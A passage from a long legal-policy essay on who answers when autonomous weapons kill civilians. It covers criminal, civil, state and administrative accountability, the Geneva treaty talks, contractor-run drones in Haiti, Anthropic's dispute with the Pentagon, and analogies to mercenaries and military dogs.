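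Lawmakers could extend the doctrine to machines, or punish commanders for negligence alone. Some commentators favour this, but others think it would violate a basic principle of criminal law, since a war crimes conviction is supposed to mark a grave moral wrong.

### Is control enough?

Ohlin thinks a commander can be guilty whether or not the machine has a guilty mind, because guilt depends on the commander's control over the crime. His argument starts with the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who ran much of the bureaucracy behind the Holocaust. The Israeli court rejected the idea that Eichmann was a cog in that bureaucracy and found that he had directed it.

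The German jurist Claus Roxin developed this into a general doctrine. A leader commits a crime through an organisation if it carries out the leader's orders as a matter of course and can easily replace any member who refuses. The leader is then guilty as a principal, not just as an accomplice. The Rome Statute similarly covers a person who commits a crime "through another person", whether or not that other person is also guilty.

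In Ohlin's view, this fits a real machine at least as well as a bureaucracy. An autonomous weapon carries out orders as a matter of course, and its parts are replaceable. It may choose its own targets, but officials in a large organisation also have discretion over details. The leader has to control whether the crime happens but doesn't need to control exactly how it is carried out.

Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that effective control over a bureaucracy does not translate easily to a complex weapon. She cites two accidents involving the American Patriot air defence system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the first, the system mistook a British aircraft for a missile, a separate system for identifying friendly aircraft failed, and the human operator approved the shot. In the second, the system detected a missile that did not exist, probably because of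 electromagnetic interference. The crew readied their own missiles while the system was set to fire automatically, and it shot down an American F-18. Both times, people were in charge but misunderstood what the system was doing.

Dickinson treats Ohlin's argument as one about command responsibility, but it rests mainly on Roxin's doctrine. That doctrine does not require a guilty subordinate, so Ohlin avoids the main obstacle. But Roxin designed it for leaders like Eichmann, who wanted the crimes to happen. An officer who sends out a well-tested drone does not want it to kill a family. Ohlin therefore explains how to convict someone who uses an autonomous weapon to commit a crime, but his argument helps little with accidents. He admits that recklessness remains a major problem for his approach.

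### Programmers and manufacturers

A programmer who deliberately makes a weapon attack civilians can be guilty of a war crime. Without that intent, the programmer is less likely to be convicted than the officer, because the programmer may not know where or how the army will use the weapon. If several people wrote the software, each may also blame the others or the operator.

The relatives could instead sue the manufacturer. Human Rights Watch looked mainly at American law, reasoning that victims who could not win there would be unlikely to win anywhere else. One of the two main kinds of product liability claim is that the weapon did not work as designed. Courts sometimes infer this from the accident itself, since brakes that work as designed do not suddenly fail. But the law of war allows some civilian deaths, so a civilian's death does not prove that a weapon malfunctioned. Courts have also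 mostly applied this kind of claim to physical defects rather than software.

The other claim is that the design was unreasonably dangerous. The relatives would normally have to show that its risks outweighed its benefits, for example by pointing to a safer design. They would need expensive experts and perhaps access to secret technology, and they may find few similar weapons to compare it with. A warning would not have helped much, because everyone knows weapons are dangerous and nobody can predict exactly when an autonomous one will go wrong.

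*Mind the Gap* also says that American manufacturers are immune from suits over designs that the government specified and over wartime activities. The first immunity still exists, but the Supreme Court removed most of the basis for the second in April 2026, in *Hencely*. A company that hid a known fault from the army would now be in a weaker position than the report suggests, though the relatives would still have to prove the fault.

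### The state

Suing the army itself is harder. The American government's immunities would usually block the suit, and other countries have similar protections. The British Supreme Court let the families of soldiers killed in Iraq sue the government, but said the government would remain immune for high-level policy and for decisions made in the heat of battle.

International law is more favourable on one point, because Article 4 makes the army's conduct the state's own, including choosing a weapon, setting its limits and launching it. The weapon is the army's equipment, and its strike results from what the army did, as a missile's impact does. Even if the weapon were treated as an actor, it would be acting as part of the army. The state therefore cannot avoid responsibility by saying that the weapon chose the target or behaved unexpectedly.

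But the strike must also have breached an obligation. The law of war forbids directing attacks at civilians and requires armies to take feasible precautions, including doing what they can to check their targets, so an attack that kills a civilian by mistake is not always a breach. If the army tested the drone properly and used it only in suitable terrain, the state can argue that it broke no rule. Skipping the tests would probably be a breach, even if no individual is guilty of a crime.

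Article 4 therefore closes the gap, at least in theory, when an army has been careless, but not when nobody could reasonably have prevented the accident.

### The case for a ban

Human Rights Watch concluded that states should ban fully autonomous weapons, partly because of these gaps. It argued that punishment deters future crimes and gives victims the satisfaction of seeing a guilty person condemned. A court can convict a soldier who commits a crime even when the commander knew nothing about it, but if a machine does the same thing, there is nobody to convict, and the machine could do it repeatedly before anyone had a duty to stop it.

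The report discusses paying victims without proof of fault, as some countries do for injuries caused by vaccines. It says this would help victims but would not be accountability, because nobody would be blamed, and that few governments would be likely to agree to pay. It also argues that rules restricting the weapons to safe places would not be enough. Defenders of cluster munitions used to say that armies could fire them lawfully at a target in an empty desert, but even generally responsible armies used them widely in populated areas.

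This is a good argument against weapons that choose targets without meaningful human control, which is how the report defines full autonomy. It is weaker against a drone that can attack only one kind of target in an area chosen by a commander. The comparison with soldiers is also misleading, because a machine has no guilty mind. If it kills a civilian, its act is closer to a soldier's honest mistake than to a war crime.

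### Do human mistakes leave the same gap?

A comparison with human soldiers is central to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller's defence of autonomous weapons in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He accepts that these weapons will sometimes kill civilians in ways nobody foresaw, and that nobody will then be criminally responsible. But the same is true when wind blows bombs off course, or when a soldier shoots a child because he mistakes a stuffed animal for a grenade. An honest mistake rules out a war crime even if it was grossly negligent. Heller thinks the important question is whether autonomous weapons will make such mistakes more often than people do, and he expects them to eventually make fewer.

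Heller also thinks critics exaggerate the difficulty of finding the right person among the many who design, approve and use a weapon, because it is enough if one of them is guilty. Suppose a weapon confuses police uniforms with military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it may not have known about this weakness, but the programmer who tested it may have. Heller says a court could then convict the programmer of aiding and abetting a war crime.

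In that example, it would be hard to convict the programmer as an accomplice, because an accomplice normally has to help with somebody else's crime. The officer was innocent, and a machine cannot commit a crime. Prosecutors might do better to argue that the programmer committed the crime through the unwitting officer, which is closer to Ohlin's approach. They would still have to show that the programmer knew or accepted that the weapon would be used near policemen.

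Heller is more convincing about supervisors. Command responsibility still applies between a commander and the soldiers who operate the machine. If one of them deliberately uses it to kill civilians, the commander may be liable for failing to prevent or punish that crime. The Yugoslav tribunal held in the case of the Bosnian commander Naser Orić that prosecutors need not name the culprits if they can show that the culprits belonged to a group under the superior's control. Managers at a software company could be liable in the same way for their programmers' crimes, though the test for civilian superiors is more lenient.

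Marta Bo rejects the comparison between people and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a direct reply to Heller. Armies mostly use AI together with people, and each influences the other's mistakes. Programmers choose the training data and decide what counts as a target, and the software's suggestions then shape what soldiers do. Bo cites a magazine's report on Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as possible targets. One source said people normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. If the target is a civilian, it makes little sense to ask whether the person or the software made the mistake.

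She also doubts that anyone can show whether machines or soldiers make fewer mistakes. Test results come from a sample of data and may not hold in a new war, and there are no good statistics on how often soldiers misidentify targets. The drone that kills one family in 2,000 is an idealised case because the army knew the error rates of both the drone and human crews. In practice, a commander may have a manufacturer's figure for the machine and nothing reliable to compare it with.

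Bo admits that the gap for human mistakes exists but denies that it is inevitable. It exists partly because the law of war crimes focuses on intended harm, and partly because governments have shown little interest in pursuing anything else. When several officers each make a small error in approving an attack, each can believe that the others were responsible. Calling the result a "mistake" can hide failures that somebody should have corrected.

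She expects three parts of criminal law to need rethinking:

- *The act.* Courts will have to decide who launches an attack when a machine selects the target. They will also have to decide when programmers, or the officials who review the legality of new weapons, can be liable for it.
- *The guilty mind.* The law will have to pay more attention to people who knew of a risk, and to those who should have stopped an attack but did nothing.
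- *Causation.* A programmer's choice may come long before the death. Courts will probably ask whether the result was foreseeable, which may be impossible to determine for some kinds of AI.

Bo knew of no prosecution over a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system, so any account of how courts will handle these questions is a prediction. She worries that they will blame the nearest person. Studies of aviation accidents found that pilots were still blamed even as automated systems took over more of the flying.

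Heller is largely right about present law, and Bo is right that states could change it. But making recklessness a clearer basis for conviction would not mean that someone could be convicted in every case. A commander who takes a small, well-understood risk for a good military reason is not reckless. The reform would mainly make it easier to convict officers who ignored warnings or approved targets without really checking them. Most victims would want a court to hold these officers responsible, and the officers would find it harder to blame the machine.

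### War torts

In *War Torts*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016) proposes making states pay for the harm instead of seeking someone to convict. She imagines an armed vessel that patrols a fixed area and attacks anything it identifies as an enemy warship. It sinks a cruise ship, although nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. Crootof thinks such weapons are too useful to ban but too unpredictable to leave unregulated. Domestic courts faced a similar problem during the Industrial Revolution, when machines injured many people without anyone intending it, and modern tort law developed in response.

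Crootof defines a war tort as a serious violation of the law of war for which a state is responsible, whether or not any individual is guilty. She argues for strict liability, so victims would not have to prove that anyone was careless. She prefers to hold states liable because they can pay compensation and change how they build and use the weapons. In her view, this would mostly clarify existing law, since states are already responsible for serious violations by their armed forces.

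Dickinson doubts it would achieve much. If states are already responsible, it is unclear what the new label adds. Few international courts could hear the claims, and states are often reluctant to bring cases before the ICJ. Victims who sued in national courts would face the usual immunities.

*War Torts* (Crootof 2022), which shares its main title with the 2016 article, answers part of this criticism by proposing that states pay for civilian harm in war even when the act that caused it was lawful. At present, nobody owes compensation for lawful harm. Under the 2016 proposal, relatives of the family in the car would have to show that the strike violated the law of war, which the army could dispute. Under the later one, they would only have to show that the army's attack had caused the deaths.

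A duty to pay would also give governments a financial reason to build weapons that make fewer mistakes. But a rich state might treat the payments as an ordinary cost of war, and Human Rights Watch's objection that compensation doesn't assign blame to anyone still applies. The biggest obstacle is that states would have to agree to this, and those that fight most often would have the least reason to sign because they would owe the most.

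### Inquiries and discipline

Dickinson prefers to build on "administrative accountability", her term for the internal inquiries and discipline that governments already use. Neither requires proof of intent, and an inquiry can examine an organisation as well as a person. She finds a legal basis for this approach in the Geneva Conventions, which require states to suppress all violations, including those that are not crimes.

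Her main example involved no autonomous weapon. On 3 October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. An Army inquiry found a long series of errors:

- The aircraft left early, before its crew had received the list of protected sites, which included the hospital.
- Its video link failed, so senior commanders could not see what it was looking at.
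- Insurgents fired on it, which disrupted its targeting system.
- Soldiers on the ground confirmed the target without being able to see it.
- Senior officers had both the list and the coordinates but did not notice that they matched.

The inquiry concluded that some of those involved had violated the law of war but had not committed war crimes. Sixteen people, including a general, received penalties ranging from retraining and letters of reprimand to removal from command. The Secretary of Defense also ordered reviews of training, command systems and the rules for using force. Human rights groups thought there should have been a criminal trial. But the errors in Kunduz closely resemble those Bo expects when people and machines choose targets together, and the inquiry could deal with all of them at once.

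The Patriot accidents are closer to the subject. An expert task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, studied the system's performance and recommended ways to reduce the risk. According to Dickinson, the task force's report led to significant reforms. She also cites a US Central Command inquiry that blamed nobody, though it found that a pilot had rushed his decision to bomb. That inquiry probably concerned a different friendly fire incident, since in the Patriot accidents a missile battery shot down aircraft.

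After the drone strike on the family, an inquiry could examine who had approved the error rate, whether the tests matched local conditions, and whether anyone had ignored earlier reports. It could recommend grounding the drones to prevent more deaths.

Dickinson acknowledges that this approach has limits. Officers decide whether to open an inquiry and how severe the penalties should be, and they may not be independent of the people they are investigating. The military law expert Eugene Fidell criticised the Kunduz inquiry for being closed to the public. He would have preferred a formal, partly public court of inquiry, and he wanted to take decisions about prosecution away from the chain of command. Dickinson also wants the Pentagon to say more clearly which accidents with autonomous weapons would require an investigation. American policy, as she described it in 2018, covered possible violations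 of the law of war, so an army could decide that a wrongful strike was a technical fault and stop investigating.

An inquiry also does not by itself give the relatives compensation or a right to take part. It works best in an army that wants to know what went wrong.

### The talks in Geneva

States could settle some of these questions by treaty. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Jurist reports that the convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The 128 member states decide by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented one. The United States preferred voluntary standards, and Russia argued that existing law was sufficient. The campaign group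 Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding treaty or were open to negotiating one.

The conference told a group of government experts to draw up an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules.

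The experts have yet to work out the substantive provisions, so there is no agreed rule on responsibility. In 2019 the convention's members endorsed non-binding guiding principles, under which humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to machines, and armies should operate such weapons within a responsible chain of human command. The principles do not specify which person should answer for a mistake, or whether carelessness is enough for a conviction.

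Dickinson suggested in 2018 that the deadlocked talks could try to improve administrative accountability, which governments that oppose a ban should find easier to accept. A new instrument could, for example, require armies to record who authorised each use of an autonomous weapon, investigate every strike that kills a civilian, and publish what they find. These requirements would not need a new crime, and they would make it harder for an army to say that nobody had made the decision.

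## What happens when contractors supply or operate the machines?

Companies build most of the weapons discussed so far, and they often help run them. When such a weapon kills the wrong people, investigators may have to trace a decision through both a machine and a company. In 2018 Dickinson argued that tracing it through both is harder than dealing with the two problems separately. Real cases since then include armed drones in Haiti and a contract dispute between the Pentagon and an AI company.

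### How contractors and machines divide a decision to kill

According to Dickinson's chapter on drones and contractors, a single 24-hour patrol by armed, remote-controlled Predator or Reaper drones could require up to 350 people, many of them contractors. Contractors maintained the aircraft, reportedly loaded weapons onto them at bases overseas, and sometimes steered them during takeoff and landing. The US Air Force said contractors did not pilot the drones during the targeting part of a mission or make targeting decisions.

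That claim is hardest to maintain for those who analyzed live video. Contractors often did this work, and many knew better than their military colleagues what was normal on the ground. If an analyst says that the men beside a truck are carrying rifles, an officer still formally decides whether to strike, but the decision depends mostly on what the analyst saw. Dickinson cites a 2013 Washington Post report suggesting that a contractor watching drone footage had essentially directed a Navy SEAL to a particular target.

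With an autonomous weapon, the people who write the targeting criteria, build the software and supply the intelligence each make part of the decision in advance, and nobody picks the individual target. If some of them work for companies, they are outside the chain of command, and an official who supervises a large contract only in general terms probably does not have effective control over them.

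Dickinson concludes that using contractors and autonomous weapons together very likely creates a problem worse than the sum of the two. One reason is that each removes a way of investigating the other. Investigators can at least look for the person who fired when a contractor shoots somebody, and they can work up the chain of command when an army's own machine goes wrong. They may be able to do neither when the machine is run partly by contractors.

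### Nuremberg and the problem of ignorant participants

International law has tried before to deal with crimes in which many people each played a small part. At Nuremberg, prosecutors asked the tribunal to declare six Nazi organisations criminal, including the SS, the Gestapo and the military high command. Such a declaration would have allowed later courts to convict people for membership alone.

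The judges agreed for only three of the six groups. They required that a group's members had organised around a common purpose and that the group was connected with the crimes. They also exempted members who had not known of the crimes or whom the state had drafted, unless they had personally taken part. Later courts still had to consider what each member knew, which the prosecutors had hoped to avoid. Dickinson writes that most people regard the experiment as a failure, but the judges had good reason to be cautious, because they did not want to punish innocent people. Under a similar rule for drone contractors, a court could convict a mechanic because of where he worked.

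The philosopher David Luban, whom Dickinson draws on, saw moral responsibility in bureaucracies as a central problem of modern life. Hannah Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody". Thousands of people helped to carry out the Nazis' murders, and many thought of themselves as cogs in a machine and held the machine responsible instead. Luban rejected this excuse because those who did not know about the murders had deliberately avoided finding out. He thought the harder case was a bureaucracy in which each person really does not know about the crimes the organization is committing.

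Dickinson thinks that automation and contracting together may produce such a case, because each contractor handles one part of a drone's work and may not know its larger purpose. This seems exaggerated for someone who loads missiles onto a Reaper. Like a munitions factory worker, the loader knows what the missiles are for but not whether a particular strike will be lawful. The claim is more plausible for a programmer whose employer sells image-recognition software that an army later builds into a weapon. Robinson, in *AI Defense Contracts and the Legal Limits of Autonomous Weapons*, notes that private developers may see little of how armies use their systems.

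### Who would answer for a Harpy?

Dickinson's main example is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that a person launches and that then finds an enemy radar and dives into it. Suppose a Harpy kills a large number of civilians, out of proportion to the military value of the radar. Dickinson lists the people who might be responsible:

- whoever had the job of overriding the weapon
- the commander of the area where the army used it
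- the people who set the policy for using it
- the people who drafted the targeting criteria
- the engineers who designed it to apply those criteria
- anyone who supplied intelligence that it relied on

Some of the people involved could plausibly stand trial. The American and British governments have said that the last person to make a decision about the weapon's operation should be responsible. Dickinson finds this inadequate, because no one person really made the decision to strike.

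But Heller's reply about long lists of candidates applies here too, since only one of them needs to be guilty. Whoever orders the launch has to consider whether the expected civilian deaths would be excessive, so that officer is an obvious person to investigate first.

When an officer relies on a contractor, the army can have fewer ways to punish a mistake. For example, a company's analyst might report that the radar stands in open country when it is next to a block of flats. If the analyst was careless but not reckless, and the officer had no reason to doubt the report, probably neither has committed a war crime. The army could still discipline an analyst in uniform, as it did some of those involved at Kunduz, but it can do little more about a contractor than have the company remove the analyst from the job.

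A contractor's involvement may, however, help a family seeking damages, because *Hencely* may allow a suit against a company that worked carelessly and violated its instructions. The family would still have to persuade a court that it could judge the company's analysis without also judging the military's decision to strike. Dickinson's conclusion is therefore more convincing for criminal responsibility, the chapter's main concern, than for civil claims.

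Dickinson also worries that drones and contractors weaken political accountability. Both reduce the number of soldiers at risk, which makes it easier for a president to use force without Congress's approval. In 2011, Obama administration lawyers argued that the air campaign in Libya was too limited to require that approval.

### Armed drones in Haiti

Human pilots fly the explosive drones used against gangs in Haiti, so the drones are not autonomous weapons. Il Post's *La campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang di Haiti* (2026) explains that the pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone until it explodes. A private company plays a large part in the campaign, though exactly how large is unclear.

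Haitian Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé's government created a unit called the Task Force, which has used explosive drones since March 2025, mostly in the capital, Port-au-Prince. According to The Republic, the unit combines police units with private contractors, and the national police do not oversee it. The contractors include Vectus Global, a company run by Erik Prince, the former head of Blackwater.

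According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the UN mission in Haiti attributes the drone attacks to the Task Force, operating with support from Vectus. Il Post says that nearly 200 foreign contractors carry out the bombing themselves. JURIST's *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights group says* reports that the US ambassador confirmed a contract for Vectus to supply drones, but that other countries had received no information about the Task Force's mandate or membership. Amnesty International's *Haiti* calls on the authorities to say who operates the drones and under what legal framework.

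Human Rights Watch counted at least 1,243 people killed by drones in Haiti between 1 March 2025 and 21 January 2026. They included 17 children and 43 adults who reportedly did not belong to criminal groups. On 20 September 2025, a drone exploded outside a sports complex where a gang leader was giving presents to children. It killed nine children and one other person who was not a gang member. bne IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months* reports that the deadliest single strike killed 57 people.

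The number of dead bystanders could be much higher. Relatives and gang members told Il Post that the drones had killed hundreds of civilians, though gang members have an obvious motive to claim this. The number of strikes is also uncertain. Human Rights Watch's count covers about 140 attacks, but Paton Walsh and Hu (2026) report more than 2,000 strikes in *Inside Erik Prince's secretive operation taking on Haiti's gangs*. Their figure covers about nine more months and may count individual drones rather than operations.

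The UN's figures suggest that drones now harm fewer bystanders. In the first quarter of 2026, they killed or injured at least 69 people who were not found to be gang members, according to Common Dreams. HaitiLibre's *At least 1,408 people were killed and 656 injured in Haiti* gives nine civilians for the second quarter, and Global Issues' *Haiti* (2026) gives 14 people, apparently all bystanders, for the third. At a congressional hearing in July, an American official said the operations had become "more and more discriminant". But gangs have also left some of the central districts the drones used to hit most, so the drop may simply reflect fewer strikes in crowded places.

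Counting only bystanders may understate how many of the killings were unlawful. In a war, an army may attack enemy fighters even when they pose no immediate threat, but police may normally kill only to protect life. Prince told CNN that Haiti's gang members are criminals and that "the best place for them is in the ground". The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has said the use of lethal force against the gangs was unnecessary, disproportionate and probably unlawful.

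The UN said in September that security operations had helped stop the gangs from expanding in Haiti's capital. The UN Panel of Experts on Haiti's *Interim report of the Panel of Experts on Haiti* (2026) gives private contractors part of the credit but calls the gains fragile. These gains give Haitians a reason to want the operations to continue, but deaths should still be investigated. According to Internazionale's *Gangs tighten grip on Haiti despite more aggressive policing, UN report finds* (2026), a UN report found in March that nobody appeared to have opened an investigation into whether the operations were legal, and that victims had no accountability mechanism.

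This is an enforcement gap, because a human pilot aims each drone and somebody directs that pilot, but the government has not publicly identified either of them. Haiti would find it hard to deny responsibility, since its police take part and its prime minister's government created the unit. But victims of new strikes may first have to establish whose drone it was, because soldiers from El Salvador, who arrived in late October, also use explosive drones.

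The United States has some influence over the company but has made little use of it. A State Department official told Reuters that Americans working for Vectus did not have to disclose their activities, because they were contractors for a foreign government, and that the United States did not oversee the company's operations. But according to NewsOne, the department had licensed Vectus to export its services to Haiti, so it could presumably attach conditions to the licence or withdraw it. In July the Pentagon was planning to formalise coordination between Vectus, the Task Force and a UN-backed force in Haiti. Representative Joaquin Castro, a Democrat, promised closer congressional oversight.

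MEJA would probably not cover Vectus's staff, because they work for Haiti rather than for an American agency. The Torture Victim Protection Act fits better than it did for Abu Ghraib, because Vectus works for a foreign state. But relatives would have to sue an individual, and they do not know who flew the drone. The Act also requires a deliberate killing, which might exclude the accidental death of a bystander.

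### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic, unlike Vectus, wanted to limit what its government client could do. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using the company's AI model, Claude, for military operations in 2024. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

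Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the dispute that followed, based on the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk.

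The Pentagon could have let the contract end and bought another company's model. According to MeriTalk, the designation goes further because it also stops other companies from using Claude in their work for the department. Notice & Comment points out that the department invoked a rarely used statute instead of ending the relationship through ordinary procurement.

Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, although it said it did not intend to use Claude in either of those ways. President Trump accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the government.

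The department had relied on two separate laws, so the company sued in two courts. A federal court in San Francisco temporarily blocked one designation on 26 March, according to a brief by Anthropic (2026). *Anthropic Beat the Pentagon in Court* (Isenberg, 2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin ruled that designation unlawful on 27 August, finding that it was arbitrary and that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech.

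The other case went to the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. It thought the financial risk to one company mattered less than the danger of "judicial management" of how the department obtained AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk.

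Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth denied the company the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because since 2018 the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

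### Should a supplier be able to restrict military uses?

These rulings concern what the government may do to a supplier that refuses its terms, but leave open whether suppliers should impose terms of their own.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues for the America First Policy Institute that a company is free to criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of essential AI that reserves control over lawful military uses leaves the armed forces unsure what they can rely on. Such control also raises a democratic objection, because voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a weapon, but the public cannot vote out a company's directors. A company can also change its terms, as Anthropic had already done by loosening them for national security customers. If the few companies that make the best models all adopted the same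 ban, they would in effect be setting military policy.

On the other hand, one supplier's ban leaves the government free to buy a different model or build its own. The supplier can use a ban to prevent a use of force but not to order one, though soldiers could die because they lack a tool that would have protected them. The company that trained a model may also know more than its military users about how the model fails.

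Two of the D.C. Circuit judges unintentionally gave some support to this view. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They suggested that this justified the department's view of Claude as a risk, but unpredictability is an equally good reason not to let a model choose whom to kill.

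A contract that allows any lawful use is also a limited safeguard, because states have not agreed on binding rules for autonomous weapons and the department would be the first to judge whether its own use was lawful. Such a contract does help accountability in one way, because the government cannot easily blame the supplier for a decision it insisted on making itself.

A ban might help prosecutors after a wrongful killing. If an officer used a model for something its maker had prohibited because the model was unreliable at it, they could use the ban as evidence that he knew of the risk. The victim's family could not normally sue over the breach, because they were not a party to the contract. The ban would do less to prevent the killing if the company could not see how the armed forces were using its model.

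Limits that a company and the military agree on in advance are easier to defend than company control during an operation. If the contract rules out autonomous weapons, commanders can plan for that. But a company that could switch off its model during a battle, or had to approve exceptions, would be taking part in decisions about force and would belong on Dickinson's list of people who might have to answer for them.

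Congress could impose such limits itself, as it did when it restricted the use of contract interrogators. Elected representatives would then set the limits, and the same ones could apply whichever company supplied the model.

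## How far are autonomous weapons like hired fighters?

Governments use autonomous weapons much as they use hired fighters. They give either one a task and some limits, send it where they would rather not send their own soldiers, and may learn only afterwards whom it shot. The likeness is weaker when somebody has to answer for a death, because a weapon, unlike a hired fighter, cannot be guilty of murder. The military ethicist Deane Baker uses the comparison to argue against a ban on autonomous weapons. Rebecca Crootof, who proposed war torts, thinks that all the usual comparisons misrepresent something legally important.

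### Baker on mercenaries

Baker (2022), in *Should We Ban Killer Robots?*, compares autonomous weapons with mercenaries and military dogs. He considers worries about trust, control, accountability, motive and dignity, and concludes that even together they do not justify a ban. He had argued in *The Robot Dogs of War* (2021) that some of the most common objections are overstated, misguided or dependent on circumstances. He thinks science-fiction robots are a poor guide, because a machine as intelligent as a person might itself be responsible for its actions. But many of the weapons armies are likely to field will run on fairly ordinary algorithms.

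The case against mercenaries goes back to Machiavelli. Baker, drawing on other philosophers, finds three complaints in it: mercenaries are not bloodthirsty enough, they may be tempted to seize power, and they fight for the wrong reasons. He replies that reluctance to kill may make someone a bad fighter but is hardly a moral fault. The opposite worry, that some mercenaries enjoy killing, seems more serious to him. He also thinks national armies are at least as tempted to seize power.

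Baker (2011) discusses motive in *when morally engaged are they*, a magazine article about a UN Human Rights Council resolution that condemned mercenaries however they were used. He points out that soldiers also get paid, and that people who would do anything for money are contemptible but exist in every occupation. He also doubts that one word can cover both the American airmen who flew for China against Japan before the United States entered the Second World War and Bob Denard, a Frenchman who tried four times to overthrow the government of the Comoros. In his view, contractors and soldiers are both agents of the state, so what matters is who uses them and for what. He compares contractors to boxcutters, which nobody would ban just because hijackers had used them.

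Baker is right that pay alone does not make a fighter immoral. He adds that national armies have carried out far more atrocities and coups than contractors have, but armies are much larger, so the totals do not show which is more dangerous relative to its size. Wagner's march on Moscow showed that a hired force can turn on the government that pays it. Even if contractors and soldiers are morally alike, they are subject to different legal rules on who can try them, who can sue their employer and whether the state is responsible for what they do.

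A reader's comment below the article objects that contractors, unlike tools, can choose whether to obey. This is a good objection, and it suggests that the boxcutter comparison fits an autonomous gun better than a guard. The gun has no greed or ambition, so most of Machiavelli's complaints do not apply to it. Trust in the gun depends on its reliability, which an army can test. But a client also controls a company through its motives, by offering a bonus or threatening to hire a rival. *Private Military Companies and Civil-Military Relations Theory*, an earlier thesis by Baker, discusses control of such companies in terms of monitoring and punishment. An army can monitor a gun, perhaps more closely than a guard, but it can punish only the people who make or use it.

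### The dog and its handler

Special forces use "combat assault dogs" that wear cameras, run into buildings and attack anyone who is armed. Baker cites an unconfirmed newspaper report that one of these dogs killed a gunman in northern Syria in 2018 before its handler entered the building. Baker knows of no published objection to using dogs as weapons, apart from concern for the dogs.

Baker thinks a dog that hurts somebody leaves no accountability gap. Principles into Practice's *What is meant by “an accountability gap”?*, a training tool for British defence researchers, summarises his argument. If a dog "goes rogue" and hurts somebody, its owner or handler has to answer for it, and investigators may also question the trainer or even the breeder. The authorities may destroy the dog, but in Baker's words there is "no sense in which this is a punishment for the dog". The tool adds that somebody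 who looks after a neighbour's dog is accountable if it bites the postman, but the neighbour shares the responsibility if he never mentioned that it dislikes postmen. A manufacturer that hides a weakness in its weapon is in a similar position to the neighbour.

*When Robots Go To War* uses the same comparison. Military dogs are conscious, but they have no duties that an army could punish them for neglecting, and nobody thinks this makes them unusable.

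Baker's comparison with a dog shows that people can decide in advance who will answer for something that acts by itself. But this does not make the handler blameworthy, since he may have trained the dog well, kept it on a short lead and had no warning that it would bite a child. Many countries make the owner pay even without proof of fault. In war the owner would be the army, which the victim's family usually cannot sue. The comparison therefore works better as a model for a new law than as a description of the present one.

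A handler also works with one dog at close range and learns its habits, whereas an officer might have dozens of guns whose behaviour changed with the last software update. Baker could reply that the officer should use fewer guns or refuse the update, and this seems right when nobody needs the weapon urgently.

### Crootof's case against the analogies

Crootof (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, starts from the fact that the law regulates the design of weapons but the conduct of soldiers. Choosing a comparison can therefore decide a legal question before anyone has argued it. For example, armies must distinguish between civilians and military targets. If an autonomous gun counts as a weapon, it meets this requirement as long as an army can use it somewhere without endangering civilians indiscriminately. If it is more like a soldier, it has to tell civilians from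 fighters by itself, which Crootof did not think such weapons could do in 2018.

Crootof finds that both sides of the debate switch between treating autonomous weapons as soldiers and treating them as weapons. Campaigners for a ban describe robot soldiers that nobody can hold to account, then cite successful bans on other weapons. Their opponents say that autonomous weapons are only weapons, then argue that they would be more humane than soldiers because they never get tired or want revenge. Crootof admits doing the same in her earlier work.

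She considers four comparisons and rejects them all:

- Weapons do not usually change after an army has approved them. A system that learns in the field may become quite different from the one that the lawyers reviewed. If it then unexpectedly destroys a hospital, nobody is criminally liable.
- The law controls combatants through training and the threat of punishment. Training assumes that recruits have common sense and a basic morality, whereas a machine has only its data and code, and punishment would not deter it.
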